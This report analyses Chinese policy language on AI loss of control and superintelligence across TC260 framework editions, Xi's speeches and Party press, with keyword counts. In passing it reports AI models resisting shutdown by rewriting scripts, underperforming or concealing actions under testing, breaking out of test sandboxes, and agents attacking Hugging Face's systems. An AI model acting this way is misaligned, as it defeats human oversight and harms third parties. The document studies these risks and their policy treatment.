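The most worrying passages in the first eight pages of edition 3.0 do not use the term 失控. The preface says that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating itself, as models learn and improve recursively. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this process will go 超出人类的预判和掌控 (chaochu renlei de yupan he zhangkong), "beyond human foresight and command". At the start of its section on risks, the edition uses 脱离人类控制, "slipping from human control", for a danger that AI might pose to society.

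Section 2.1.1(d) is more concrete. It covers models that break rules to complete a task, take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box below it gives cases from industry reports:

- Some models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script so that they could continue a task after a user told them to stop.
- Others performed worse on purpose, or concealed what they had done, when they detected that they were being tested.
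- Models also broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

The last case closely resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left an isolated cybersecurity exercise and broke into Hugging Face's systems. TC260 did not name either company.

Section 2.2.3(c) returns to the subject, describing agents that form an intention to attack computer systems while pursuing a legitimate task. A second box describes how agents with network access could turn faulty reasoning into real attacks. These passages are much closer than the one on warehouse robots to what people who worry about AI catastrophe mean by loss of control.

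By this reading, seven passages in the first eight pages concern AI acting beyond human control: the preface, principle 1.5, the introduction to the risks, the two lettered items and the two boxes. A search for 失控 finds only principle 1.5, so its recall is one in seven. If an analyst treats each box as part of the item it illustrates, recall rises to one in five.

Adding 脱离人类控制 ("escape human control") and 掌控 ("command") to the search terms would find two more passages. The other four describe behaviour, such as refusing an order or breaking out of isolation, without using a general phrase for losing control. The first box mentions 可控性 ("controllability"), but a search for 可控 ("controllable") would also return routine official wording, including the slogan 安全可控 ("safe and controllable").

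Terms vary just as much outside the framework. CCTV News' 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？*, uses 失控, 丧失人类控制 ("loss of human control") and 失去控制 ("lose control").

The term 灾难性风险 (zainanxing fengxian, "catastrophic risk") occurs once in the same eight pages, in the opening paragraph of the principles. There, the framework makes the innovative development of AI the first priority and, later in the same sentence, proposes to study internationally agreed norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The matching paragraph of edition 1.0 does not mention catastrophic risks, so this wording is new since 2024. However, "study" is a mild verb, and one occurrence is not enough to show how much weight the framework gives the idea.

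### From a future scenario to present behaviour

In edition 1.0, TC260 already warned that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. This warning was the last item in the last category of risks, which TC260 called "ethical".

The 2025 version keeps the same sequence but adds a new first step, a sudden and unexpected "leap" (跃迁, yueqian) in intelligence. A sudden leap would leave people less time to notice and respond than gradual progress would. The heading now refers to the awakening of "self-awareness" and to AI slipping from human control (脱离人类控制).

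It is harder to tell whether the drafters' confidence also changed. They write in the Chinese text of edition 2.0 that such a leap "cannot be ruled out" (不排除), but the English in the glossary has only "may". If edition 1.0 was translated as loosely, its English does not reliably show how certain the drafters were in 2024.

Edition 2.0 also put the scenario in a new category. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that edition 1.0 divided risks into those inherent in AI and those from its use. Edition 2.0 added "derivative" risks, meaning wider effects on society and the environment, and this was one of the main changes of 2025. Geopolitechs attributes all three categories to edition 1.0, but that edition's text has only the first two.

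The other major addition in 2025 was a fifth governing principle, 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application, preventing loss of control"). Because edition 3.0 has a principle with exactly the same title, the two can be compared directly in Chinese:

| | Edition 2.0, as quoted by Tsinghua CISS | Edition 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Length without punctuation | 84 characters | 97 characters |
| Hits for 失控 | 2 | 2 |
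| What the second hit refers to | Risks that threaten human survival and development | AI agents' behaviour |
| Proposed response | Basic norms covering technical protection, value alignment and cooperative governance | International consensus, laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Final clause | Keep AI under human control at all times | The same |

The raw count is unchanged, and the rate falls by 13% only because TC260 added 13 characters. TC260 also replaced a warning about human survival with one about badly behaved agents, an important change that neither figure measures. The final clause is identical in both editions and close to Xi Jinping's language on human control, so TC260 may have repeated it in 2026 more out of political habit than fresh judgement.

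Edition 3.0 seems to have stopped using 失控 mainly for a distant threat to humanity and begun using it for agents that companies already sell. The new principle is unlikely to reflect less fear of extinction, given the rest of the opening pages. Principle 1.1 now promises timely action against risks to human survival and development, which the same principle in edition 1.0 did not mention. Edition 3.0 also adds the passages on recursive improvement and catastrophic risk.

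Wen's explanation supports this. He told CCTV News that large models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks since the end of 2025, and that what agents do online can now affect the physical world. Edition 3.0 accordingly has separate categories for risks from agents and risks from embodied AI.

The framework still gives AI escaping human control as an example of a derivative risk, a category covered in section 2.3. The eight pages included in the count end before that section, so they don't show whether the scenario still involves a sudden "leap". In September 2026, Outlook India reported that China's framework recognises that advanced AI could obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power, but the report did not specify the edition.

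### Where the English departs from the Chinese

TC260 publishes the framework in both languages, and many foreign analysts use the English. It does not always have "loss of control" where the Chinese has 失控. The Tsinghua glossary gives both versions of six passages from edition 2.0:

| Chinese | English |
|---|---|
| 防范失控 | "prevent loss of control" |
| 失控风险 (in the same principle) | "uncontrolled risks" |
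| 人工智能失控事件 | "incidents where AI loses control" |
| 人工智能失控风险 | "loss-of-control AI risks" |
| 潜在技术失控风险 | "potential risk of loss of control" |
| 核生化导武器知识、能力失控 | "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of various weapons |

An exact search for "loss of control" finds three of the six. It misses the hyphenated version and the two that use other words. One of those two is the warning about human survival, the most serious of the six, which appears in English as "uncontrolled risks". The other, an incident "where AI loses control", reverses the meaning because it sounds as though the AI was in control and then lost it.

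The English in the last row is faithful to the Chinese, but the passage is about losing control of knowledge rather than of an AI system. It concerns extremists who use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. An analyst studying catastrophic risk in general would keep this hit because the danger may be catastrophic, while one studying AI that escapes human control would discard it. The other five hits concern AI itself, although the text under 人工智能失控风险 ("loss-of-control AI risks") is largely about preventing misuse for weapons.

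The search also misses the self-replication scenario in English, because the translators rendered 脱离人类控制 as "loss of human control". A difference between an English count for one edition and a Chinese count for another would therefore reflect the translators' word choices as well as the drafters'.

In the contents list of edition 3.0, the English heading of principle 1.5 uses "loss of control" for 失控. But the translators were inconsistent about other terms, such as 衍生安全风险, which they translated as "secondary safety risks" in one heading and "derivative safety risks" in another.

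### What experts made of edition 2.0

None of the specialists who wrote about edition 2.0 counted 失控. Sheehan and Singer concluded from close reading that concern about loss of control was growing. They cited an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, whose first item requires human control at critical stages so that people make the final decisions. They also noted that TC260 proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

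These measures are stronger evidence than the new vocabulary because edition 1.0 had few comparable measures. Concordia AI observed in its newsletter AI Safety in China in 2024 that the technical measures in edition 1.0 largely lacked provisions aimed at frontier risks. The text of edition 1.0 supports this. It has two countermeasures for its "ethical" risks, which include AI taking control from humans. One is about discrimination, and the other calls for emergency controls on AI in key sectors. Under edition 2.0, by contrast, developers should test regularly whether a model might create a risk of loss of control.

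Sheehan and Singer also considered whether the drafters were writing for foreigners, in which case the warnings about human survival might be diplomacy. TC260 provided an official English translation and linked the first edition to China's Global AI Governance Initiative. But it released edition 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the United Nations General Assembly, and edition 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the main audience was domestic, which makes it more likely that the framework reflects what Chinese experts and officials think.

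Chinese commentators made larger claims. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab wrote on the regulator's website that the framework's new logic was a "major leap" from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He added that it aims to protect the long-term survival of humanity. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, regarded the discussion of extreme risks as one of the most important updates.

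Both commentators are well placed to know what the drafters intended, but they were explaining an official document to the public and had little reason to understate its importance. Wang is also not independent of TC260, since Zhou Bowen, who heads his laboratory, chairs the committee's AI safety standards group. Hong wrote that edition 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations, which overstates the change because edition 1.0 already covered help with weapons of mass destruction and AI that seizes control, though more briefly.

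### Placement and frequency

The position of loss of control in the framework changed more clearly than the frequency of the term. In 2024, AI escaping human control was the last item in a long list of risks. In 2025, preventing it became one of five governing principles. In 2026, the principle stayed, and models that deceive evaluators or refuse instructions appeared in the first group of risks, as a weakness of existing technology. This is reasonable evidence that the subject became more central to TC260's work.

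A risk's place near the front of the framework also does not show that officials would spend more money on it than on other risks. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in edition 2.0 and found it unclear how the Party ranked them. Edition 3.0 also covers many risks besides runaway AI. Its inherent risks include biased training data and foreign export controls that could cut off supplies of chips and software. China's binding rules had mainly served to control political content, and Sheehan and Singer did not expect that to change.

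Page counts are another rough guide, and they do not depend on vocabulary. According to the contents list of edition 3.0, the derivative risks, which include AI slipping from human control, take up about two pages of the Chinese text, and the technical measures against them take up about one. The principles for trustworthy AI take up two pages at the back, and a new appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine.

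According to OhmyNews, that appendix recommends that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, that a person approve high-risk operations, and that companies cancel a retired agent's credentials and shut down any leftover processes. These are practical ways to keep AI under human control, and they take up more space than any other part of the document devoted to that aim. The appendix's title, 智能体风险管理框架 ("agent risk management framework"), does not contain 失控.

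## Loss of control in leaders' speeches and the Party press in 2026

The 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework both end their principle on loss of control with a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Xi Jinping made almost the same demand in Shanghai in July 2026, and Party newspapers repeated it for months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July. A count of terms in those newspapers could easily show a sharp rise in talk of controlling AI, but the rise might come more from news of the attack, or from editors' duty to quote Xi, than from any new fear among officials.

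Most of the evidence on these speeches and articles comes from close reading. The hand counts below cover four articles, which is too few to measure a trend but enough to show how the wording spread.

### What the leaders said

Chinese leaders talked about keeping AI safe well before 2026. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that drivers can't press the accelerator with confidence unless they trust the brakes. Three months later, Xi told a Politburo study session to build systems for 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应 (jishu jiance, fengxian yujing, yingji xiangying), "technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response". He also wanted AI to be 安全、可靠、可控 (anquan, kekao, kekong), "safe, reliable and controllable". An engineer might call any predictable machine "controllable", so the word need not refer to AI that resists people.

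Xi was more explicit on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Zhang Hongshi's *People's Daily* article *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) quotes the main passage. Xi repeated his list from 2025, added laws and regulations, and warned against misuse. He then called on his audience to 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 (quebao rengong zhineng shizhong chuyu renlei kongzhi zhi xia), "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

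This passage does not contain 失控 ("loss of control"), so a search for that word alone would miss one of the clearest statements on the subject by China's top leader.

Reuters, in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, took the speech as a sign that concern about this risk had reached China's highest-level political messaging. Xi did raise the subject at the highest political level, but he did not call for a slowdown. He compared AI to a 千里马 (qianlima), a legendary horse that can cover a thousand li in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. Safety was the second of his speech's four points, after openness and innovation.

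Other officials also spoke of risk and control, but about different dangers. In September, according to The Straits Times, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models could threaten China's critical information infrastructure. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) reported that Chen also saw AI as an immediate risk to the Communist Party's hold on power. A coder should not count fear of the Party losing control of the country as fear of people losing control of AI.

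### How one decision produces hundreds of hits

Once a leader uses a set phrase, officials and editors have good reason to repeat it word for word. Repeating it shows loyalty, and a new wording might look like disagreement.

The China Media Project, a research organisation that studies Chinese political language, gives an example from Taiwan policy. In October 2022, Xi mentioned an "overall strategy for solving the Taiwan issue in the New Era" in his report to the Party congress. Weeks later, Liu Jieyi, then director of the Taiwan Affairs Office, elaborated on it in the Party journal *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"). Senior officials later cited the strategy as the basis for their work in 2024.

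If the main Party newspaper in each of China's 31 provincial-level regions published ten articles quoting the same sentence from Xi, a search would return 310 hits. They would show that the propaganda system was working, but they would not be 310 separate judgements about AI.

Qian Gang, a Chinese journalist who helped to run the China Media Project, used this repetition to devise a scale that rates political phrases from cold to hot by how often they appear in *People's Daily*. Repetition is the right thing to measure here because the scale is meant to detect which phrases the leadership is promoting and which it is letting drop. Changes in a phrase's rating can also reveal changes in the standing of the leader behind it.

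A hot rating for 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always remains under human control") would be good evidence that the Party wanted people to hear the phrase. It would be weaker evidence that its writers were worried, since they might have repeated any phrase Xi had used.

### Finding the first use

An analyst can separate first uses from repetitions by searching backwards in time for a short, distinctive part of the phrase. The last ten characters of Xi's demand work well because writers often change the verb at the beginning.

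The phrase dates back to at least September 2021, when an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology included it in a set of ethical norms for AI, next to people's right to stop an AI system at any time. It appeared again in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. An analyst who searched only texts from July 2026 onward would have wrongly credited the wording to Xi's speech.

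Other parts of the speech also resemble expert documents. Xi referred to 内生和衍生风险 (neisheng he yansheng fengxian), "inherent and derivative risks", two categories that TC260 had already used in its 2025 framework. His advisers may have taken the terms from that framework or from the experts who wrote it. Set phrases can therefore pass from specialists to leaders before spreading back down.

Concordia AI traced the list of monitoring, warnings and emergency response in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 to Xi's study session in April 2025. Xi used the list again in July 2026, this time with laws at the front, and TC260 put a very similar list into its principle on loss of control that September. The 2025 version of the principle had proposed different measures, so some of the framework's new wording probably came from Xi's speech rather than a fresh assessment of the risk.

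After finding the earliest use, the analyst can sort later uses into quotations that credit the leader, uncredited copies, adaptations, and passages that seem independent.

### Xi's phrase in four later articles

Four articles illustrate this sorting. Two days after the speech, *Qiushi*'s website published a staff commentary, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), named after Xi's line about the horse. On 24 July the same website published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI goes out of control?", 2026). *People's Daily* published Meng Fanzhe's *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (2026), whose title refers to mastering the horse, on 6 August. The fourth is Zhang's article of 1 December.

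The hand count includes titles:

| Article | Hits for 失控 | Hits for 始终处于人类控制之下 | Source of the human-control phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qiushi* website commentary, 19 July | 0 | 0 | None |
| Zhong, *Qiushi* website, 24 July | 7 | 1 | Copied from Xi without quotation marks |
| Meng, *People's Daily*, 6 August | 2 | 1 | Adapted without credit |
| Zhang, *People's Daily*, 1 December | 1 | 1 | Quoted from Xi |

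All three uses of the human-control phrase repeat Xi's speech, so they are evidence of how far the phrase spread but not of independent concern. Zhong copied 50 consecutive characters of the speech, not counting punctuation, without marking them as a quotation. Meng replaced 确保 ("ensure") with 让 ("let"), so a search for Xi's full demand would miss his version. Zhang quoted Xi exactly, then paraphrased him as 始终受控于人 (shizhong shoukong yu ren), "always controlled by people", which a search for either the phrase or the full demand would miss.

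The ten hits for 失控 are harder to sort. Seven come from Zhong's article, and they differ in how they present the danger. In one, Zhong mentions the *Terminator* films, and in another he reports that some people think fears of loss of control are exaggerated. He concludes that a growing number of people regard the risk as real.

Zhang mentions loss of control once, in a list of risks to public safety and ethics. He puts 系统失控 (xitong shikong), "systems going out of control", beside malicious use and does not explain whether he means a system that resists control or one that has broken down.

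On 18 August, *People's Daily* published Chen Bailiang and Li Minrong's *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳* (2026). Several of its sentences, including a long one about robots inspecting high and underground places, match the *Qiushi* commentary of 19 July almost word for word. Chen and Li may have copied the commentary, or both texts may draw on the same official material.

The differences are more informative than the shared sentences. Chen and Li call for better measures to 防范失控 (fangfan shikong), "prevent loss of control", and mention risks from technology going out of control. Neither passage is in the July commentary, which lists algorithmic bias, information bubbles and misuse of data as the emerging risks. The new passages suggest that 失控 had become a more natural word in an article about Xi's speech, although 防范失控 had been in the title of a TC260 principle since 2025.

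Chen and Li's article appeared in the printed newspaper, on People's Daily Online and on the website of another newspaper, *Guangming Daily*. A search that did not remove reposts would count it three times.

Some articles repeat Xi's speech without discussing loss of control. The overseas edition of *People's Daily* ran a series on the questions he asked in Shanghai. The third part, Wang Meihua's *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* (2026), takes its headline from his question about how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics. In the article, Wang worries that students who let AI write their essays will stop thinking for themselves.

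### The Hugging Face attack in the same month

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. Xi's speech on 17 July therefore can't have been a response to the news that AI agents had escaped a test. But people in China began discussing that news within days of the speech, so a monthly count would combine the effects of the speech and the news.

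The *Qiushi* website commentary of 19 July, published between the speech and OpenAI's discovery, contains neither 失控 nor the human-control phrase. Zhong's article appeared on the same website five days later, after OpenAI had acknowledged its role, and has seven hits for 失控. Zhong and Meng both wrote in response to the attack, and their articles account for nine of the ten hits in the table. This suggests that the attack did more than the speech to bring 失控 into the Party press that summer, but four articles are too few to establish this.

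A larger study could separate the two influences better. Few people would have compared AI to a 千里马 ("thousand-li horse") before Xi did, so that word marks articles influenced by his speech. The names OpenAI and 抱抱脸 (Baobaolian, "Hugging Face") mark articles about the attack. The analyst could then count 失控 separately in articles with only the first marker, only the second, both or neither. A rise in the last group would be the most interesting because neither event would obviously explain it. Meng's article has both markers, so the two sets of marked articles will overlap.

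Zhong and Meng also had reasons besides fear to write about the attack. It was a real case of AI acting outside its limits, but it also gave them an opportunity to criticise the United States and promote Chinese technology. Zhong blamed the attack partly on American policy, which he considered too market-driven and too little concerned with safety. Meng pointed out that Hugging Face's engineers had investigated it with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after safeguards kept closed models from helping.

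David Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) translates a September *Global Times* report in which three Anthropic researchers warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Reports like this raise the count of loss-of-control terms in Chinese texts, even though the people expressing the fear are American.

They can also be easy to miss. On the same day, the Chinese news site 观察者网 described a warning by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026). The headline used 脱离掌控 (tuoli zhangkong), "slip out of one's grasp", instead of 失控.

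The Straits Times reported a similar incident involving a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. By autumn, therefore, a Chinese writer who mentioned loss of control could have been thinking of Xi's speech, several real incidents or a series of foreign warnings.

The Party press also discussed catastrophe before July, and a before-and-after comparison needs to account for that. In January 2026, *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a conversation about superintelligence between Peng Fei, one of its commentators, and Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. In a republished copy, Peng uses 失控 twice in one question. Zeng replies that it would be better to slow down a little than to lead human society into a danger that is 万劫不复 (wanjie bufu), "beyond all hope of recovery".

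Zeng returned to the subject at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July. 观察者网's *“AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在”* (2026) quoted him in its headline as saying that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction. He spoke a week before the attack on Hugging Face and almost two weeks before Xi's speech.

Other writers in the Party press dismissed such fears. In June, the theory journal *Hongqi Wengao* published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), in which Yang Jianlei argued that panic about machines replacing humans came from misunderstanding the technology and could lead to strategic mistakes. Yang called AI a tool that extends human abilities and has no consciousness. The summer's articles would look like a reversal if Yang's article were the only baseline, but like nothing new if they were compared only with Zeng's remarks.

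### *Qiushi* on an "intelligence explosion"

The strongest new language appeared in a *Qiushi* article that *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) dates to 16 November. According to its summary, the article warned that in an event it called 智能爆发 (zhineng baofa), AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival.

jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the 2025 analysis of TC260's framework, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* certainly has the rank. *Lianhe Zaobao*'s *习近平：过不了互联网这关就无法长期执政 非危言耸听* (2026) describes it as the official journal of the Party's Central Committee, and officials read it to learn how the Party wants them to understand policy.

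However, *People's Daily* is also an organ of the Central Committee, and Zeng's warning there in January was about as grave. It went further in one respect, because Zeng was willing to slow AI development, which the *Qiushi* article did not call for, according to jacquesthibs. The main difference is that readers would take the warning as Zeng's view, not necessarily the newspaper's, because he was speaking as an expert in an interview. *China Daily* also attached a disclaimer to its English extracts, *Superintelligence development* (2026), that the views were not necessarily its own. Sheehan's claim is easier to defend if it concerns arguments that an outlet makes itself rather than attributes to an outside expert.

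As jacquesthibs notes, some readers may take the November article as *Qiushi*'s own view rather than a change in policy. A journal article does not give ministries new duties. *Qiushi* also publishes many kinds of author, and an article signed by Xi carries far more weight than one by an academic, so a count of *Qiushi* articles should record each article's byline.

The issue of 1 December shows why the byline and the original date both matter. *Lianhe Zaobao* reported that the issue would include an article by Xi on managing the internet. In the passages on AI that the newspaper described, Xi called for labels on AI-generated content and action against misuse, and did not mention loss of control. The article was the text of a speech from November 2025. Counting it by publication date would make Xi's year-old remarks look like his response to the events of 2026.

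The translation of 智能爆发 is also uncertain. English-speaking researchers use "intelligence explosion" for a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and the usual Chinese translation is 智能爆炸 (zhineng baozha). 爆炸 describes a bomb exploding, while writers use 爆发 for a volcanic eruption, an epidemic's outbreak or any sudden surge, including in sales. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 as the looser "intelligence burst".

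The context makes "explosion" a reasonable translation. A burst of new AI products would not explain why AI might develop its own goals and threaten human survival. Chinese companies were also openly discussing self-improving AI at the time. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the general idea of self-improvement "very plain". Even if "burst" is the better translation, the article still warned of a threat to human survival.

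A search for 智能爆炸 would miss the *Qiushi* article. Adding 智能爆发 would bring in false matches from routine phrases such as 人工智能爆发式增长 (rengong zhineng baofashi zengzhang), "explosive growth in AI", so business news alone could quickly raise the number of hits.

The article came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. *Qiushi*'s editors may have wanted to prepare Party members for an agreement or to signal seriousness to Washington, but the timing alone can't establish either motive.

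### Whether the new phrase spread

If the leadership had approved 智能爆发 as a set phrase, other officials and newspapers should have begun to repeat it. There is little sign that they did in the first two weeks.

On 26 November, Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a research institute linked to China's intelligence services, wrote about new security threats on the front page of *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reported that he named deepfakes, psychological manipulation and algorithmic bias as dangers from AI. Fu told officials to prepare for the worst, but the report did not mention an intelligence explosion. He wanted the state to use more AI to detect threats.

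In late November, *Global Times* responded to a *New York Times* opinion article predicting that China would soon panic about AI. Its response, *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, dismissed the prediction as fiction and described the Chinese debate as clear-eyed. To support its case, it repeated two of Xi's four points from July, on openness and on risk awareness.

Zhang's article of 1 December likewise quoted Xi's demand for human control but used neither 智能爆发 nor any phrase about human survival.

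Two weeks is a short time, and Zhang may have finished his article before *Qiushi* published its warning. *Qiushi* took weeks to fully explain even Xi's phrase on Taiwan. A fairer test would be to search *People's Daily* and ministry documents for 智能爆发 over the following year, discard the passages about growth, and record which official used it first in each institution. In late 2026, Xi's July wording was still the safer choice for a Party writer.

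## Superintelligence: competing Chinese words and the American renaming of AI

*Qiushi* uses 智能爆发 for "intelligence explosion"; the main alternative is 智能爆炸. Superintelligence, which such an explosion might produce, has at least seven Chinese names, and many Chinese writers also use the English abbreviation ASI.

Yu Huashen, an investment director in Hong Kong, used 超级智能 six times in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (2026), a column that Sina Finance published on 9 August. *People's Daily* had used 超级人工智能 (chaoji rengong zhineng, "super artificial intelligence") in the headline of its January conversation with Zeng Yi, and a search for 超级智能 would miss that headline.

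### One speech, four Chinese terms

On 22 September 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told a conference in Hangzhou that the path to superintelligence was becoming clearer. Reports of the speech make a useful small sample because they all cover the same subject, so any differences in their wording must have another cause.

In *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026), the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) wrote 超级人工智能（ASI）. Singapore's *Lianhe Zaobao* used a different word order in *阿里巴巴发布号称性能最强AI晶片* (2026), writing 人工超级智能（ASI）, "artificial superintelligence". Taiwan's United Daily News site (聯合新聞網) wrote 人工超級智慧（ASI） in *與輝達競爭！阿里發布號稱性能最強AI晶片「真武V900 」* (2026), because Taiwanese writers usually translate "intelligence" as 智慧 (zhihui) instead of 智能. Li Xinma used both 超级智能 and ASI on its own in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (2026).

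Two other reports used none of these terms. Yang Yu's *阿里吴泳铭：未来机器思考总量将达到人类的1000倍以上* (2026) and another *Lianhe Zaobao* article, *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作* (2026), instead used Wu's phrase 机器智能 (jiqi zhineng, "machine intelligence"). Both relayed his prediction that machines will do more than 1,000 times as much thinking as people. The prediction is about the quantity of thinking, so a coder would have to decide whether it also implies superhuman ability.

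Each of the four reports that named superintelligence used a different Chinese term first. Each term therefore has a 25% share, and normalised entropy is 1, the least consistent result possible. Four reports are too few to estimate Chinese usage in general, and they are not fully independent, since the Taiwanese article matches the Singaporean one almost sentence for sentence.

Wu may not have used any of the four terms. Where Li quotes him directly, Wu says "ASI" in English letters, so the Chinese versions could be the journalists' translations. If so, the sample measures how consistently journalists translate, which an analyst searching the press still needs to know.

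### What each search finds

A wider set of examples shows how little the spellings overlap:

| Wording | Dated example | Does a search for 超级智能 find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 超级智能 | Yu's column, August 2026 | Yes |
| 超级人工智能 | *People's Daily* headline, January 2026 | No |
| 人工超级智能 | *Lianhe Zaobao* on Alibaba, September 2026 | Yes, because it ends with the same four characters |
| 人工超級智慧 | United Daily News on Alibaba, September 2026 | No |
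| 超人工智能 | Chinese military academics, 2018, cited by Hannas and colleagues | No |
| 超智能 | CSET's keyword list, 2022 | No |
| ASI | Wu, as Li quoted him, September 2026 | No |

Song Bing's 超级机器智能, "machine superintelligence", is the seventh Chinese name. The evidence for 超智能 is the weakest in the table because it comes from a keyword list, which shows what researchers chose to search for rather than what Chinese authors wrote. An analyst should find 超智能 in Chinese texts before including it in a measure of consistency.

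In the Alibaba sample, a search for 超级智能 finds two of the four reports that name superintelligence, so its recall is 0.5. A search for ASI finds all four, but it also matches ASIC, the abbreviation for a chip designed for a particular task. This can produce false matches in news about a company launching AI chips.

The shorter Chinese terms also produce false matches. 超人工智能 appears in 远超人工智能 (yuan chao rengong zhineng, "far surpass AI"), and 超智能 appears in 远超智能手机 ("far surpass smartphones"). The safest approach is to search for every variant and then read the matching passages. The analyst should also count a term followed by its translation in brackets, such as 超级人工智能（ASI）, as one mention.

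### Experts, columnists and relayed warnings

Chinese experts have discussed superintelligence in some prominent venues. China Daily (2025) reported that a committee of the World Internet Conference released *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* in Wuzhen on 8 November 2025. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. According to Concordia AI, they warned that people could lose control as AI approaches superintelligence. They also proposed international emergency procedures, which could include halting a model's deployment.

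The report is best coded as an expert report from a state-organised forum, not as an official text. The Cyberspace Administration of China organises the conference. Concordia AI thought the report could influence the regulator, but found that the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. The World Internet Conference (2025) presented the report mainly as a proposal for building a global governance system.

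The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists many contributors, including staff from Alibaba Cloud and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The list is weak evidence of institutional support because it includes people who only provided comments. The academy, a think tank, gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority later that month.

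Other experts go further. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cited leading scientists' warnings that superintelligent systems might threaten human survival. According to Concordia AI's description of his essay, he used the warnings to argue for a law that would let the State Council suspend high-risk AI development, so he clearly took them seriously.

A report from a Fudan University centre uses 超级智能 without attributing the idea to anyone. One of its key points describes the risk from superintelligence as existential. Another, on relations between people and machines in a "superintelligence era", suggests ethical contracts between them. Both would count as expert use, but only the first is plainly about danger.

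Outside expert committees, the same word can appear in an endorsement of the idea, a neutral report or a rebuttal:

- **Endorsement.** Yu wrote that the most urgent threats come from technologies people create, especially superintelligence that is out of control.
- **Report.** Li relayed Wu's plan to reach superintelligence through AI that improves itself, in an article about Alibaba's products.
- **Rebuttal.** The science writer Fang Shimin, in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* (2026), said that people who expect superintelligence to wipe out humanity have read too much science fiction.

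Fang used 超级智能 four times in the free opening of that post, while Li's passage on self-improvement has one match. Raw counts would therefore make Fang seem more interested in superintelligence than Li, because matching characters does not separate warnings from denials. Excluding everything Fang wrote would also be a mistake for someone studying catastrophic risk, because he thinks AI is increasingly likely to go out of control (失控) and cause a major disaster. He thinks this could happen without superintelligence, if companies let AI rewrite itself without human judgement.

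Chinese media that relay foreign warnings may not use any word for superintelligence. The September headline that Cowhig translated from *Global Times* used 失控. In the same week, the business site Huxiu published *AI发展警告：人类不再是地球上最聪明的存在* ("AI development warning: humans are no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth", 2026). The article describes warnings from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, including one estimate that the chance of human extinction within ten years is more than 10%. Its summary and opening section contain none of the variants in the table.

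The Huxiu author noted that the 10% figure was a personal forecast and that Silicon Valley has an interest in presenting itself as the only guardian of a dangerous technology. He still found the danger hard to dismiss as science fiction, because the people raising the alarm build the models or work on making them safe. Without a category for mixed cases like this one, two coders will probably disagree about how to classify it.

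### The American renaming and Beijing's reply

On 22 September 2026, the day of Wu's speech, President Donald Trump made the term harder to count. He told the United Nations General Assembly that American government documents would replace "artificial" with "super", according to Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. The new name, "super intelligence" or SI, would cover ordinary chatbots as well as any future system more capable than people.

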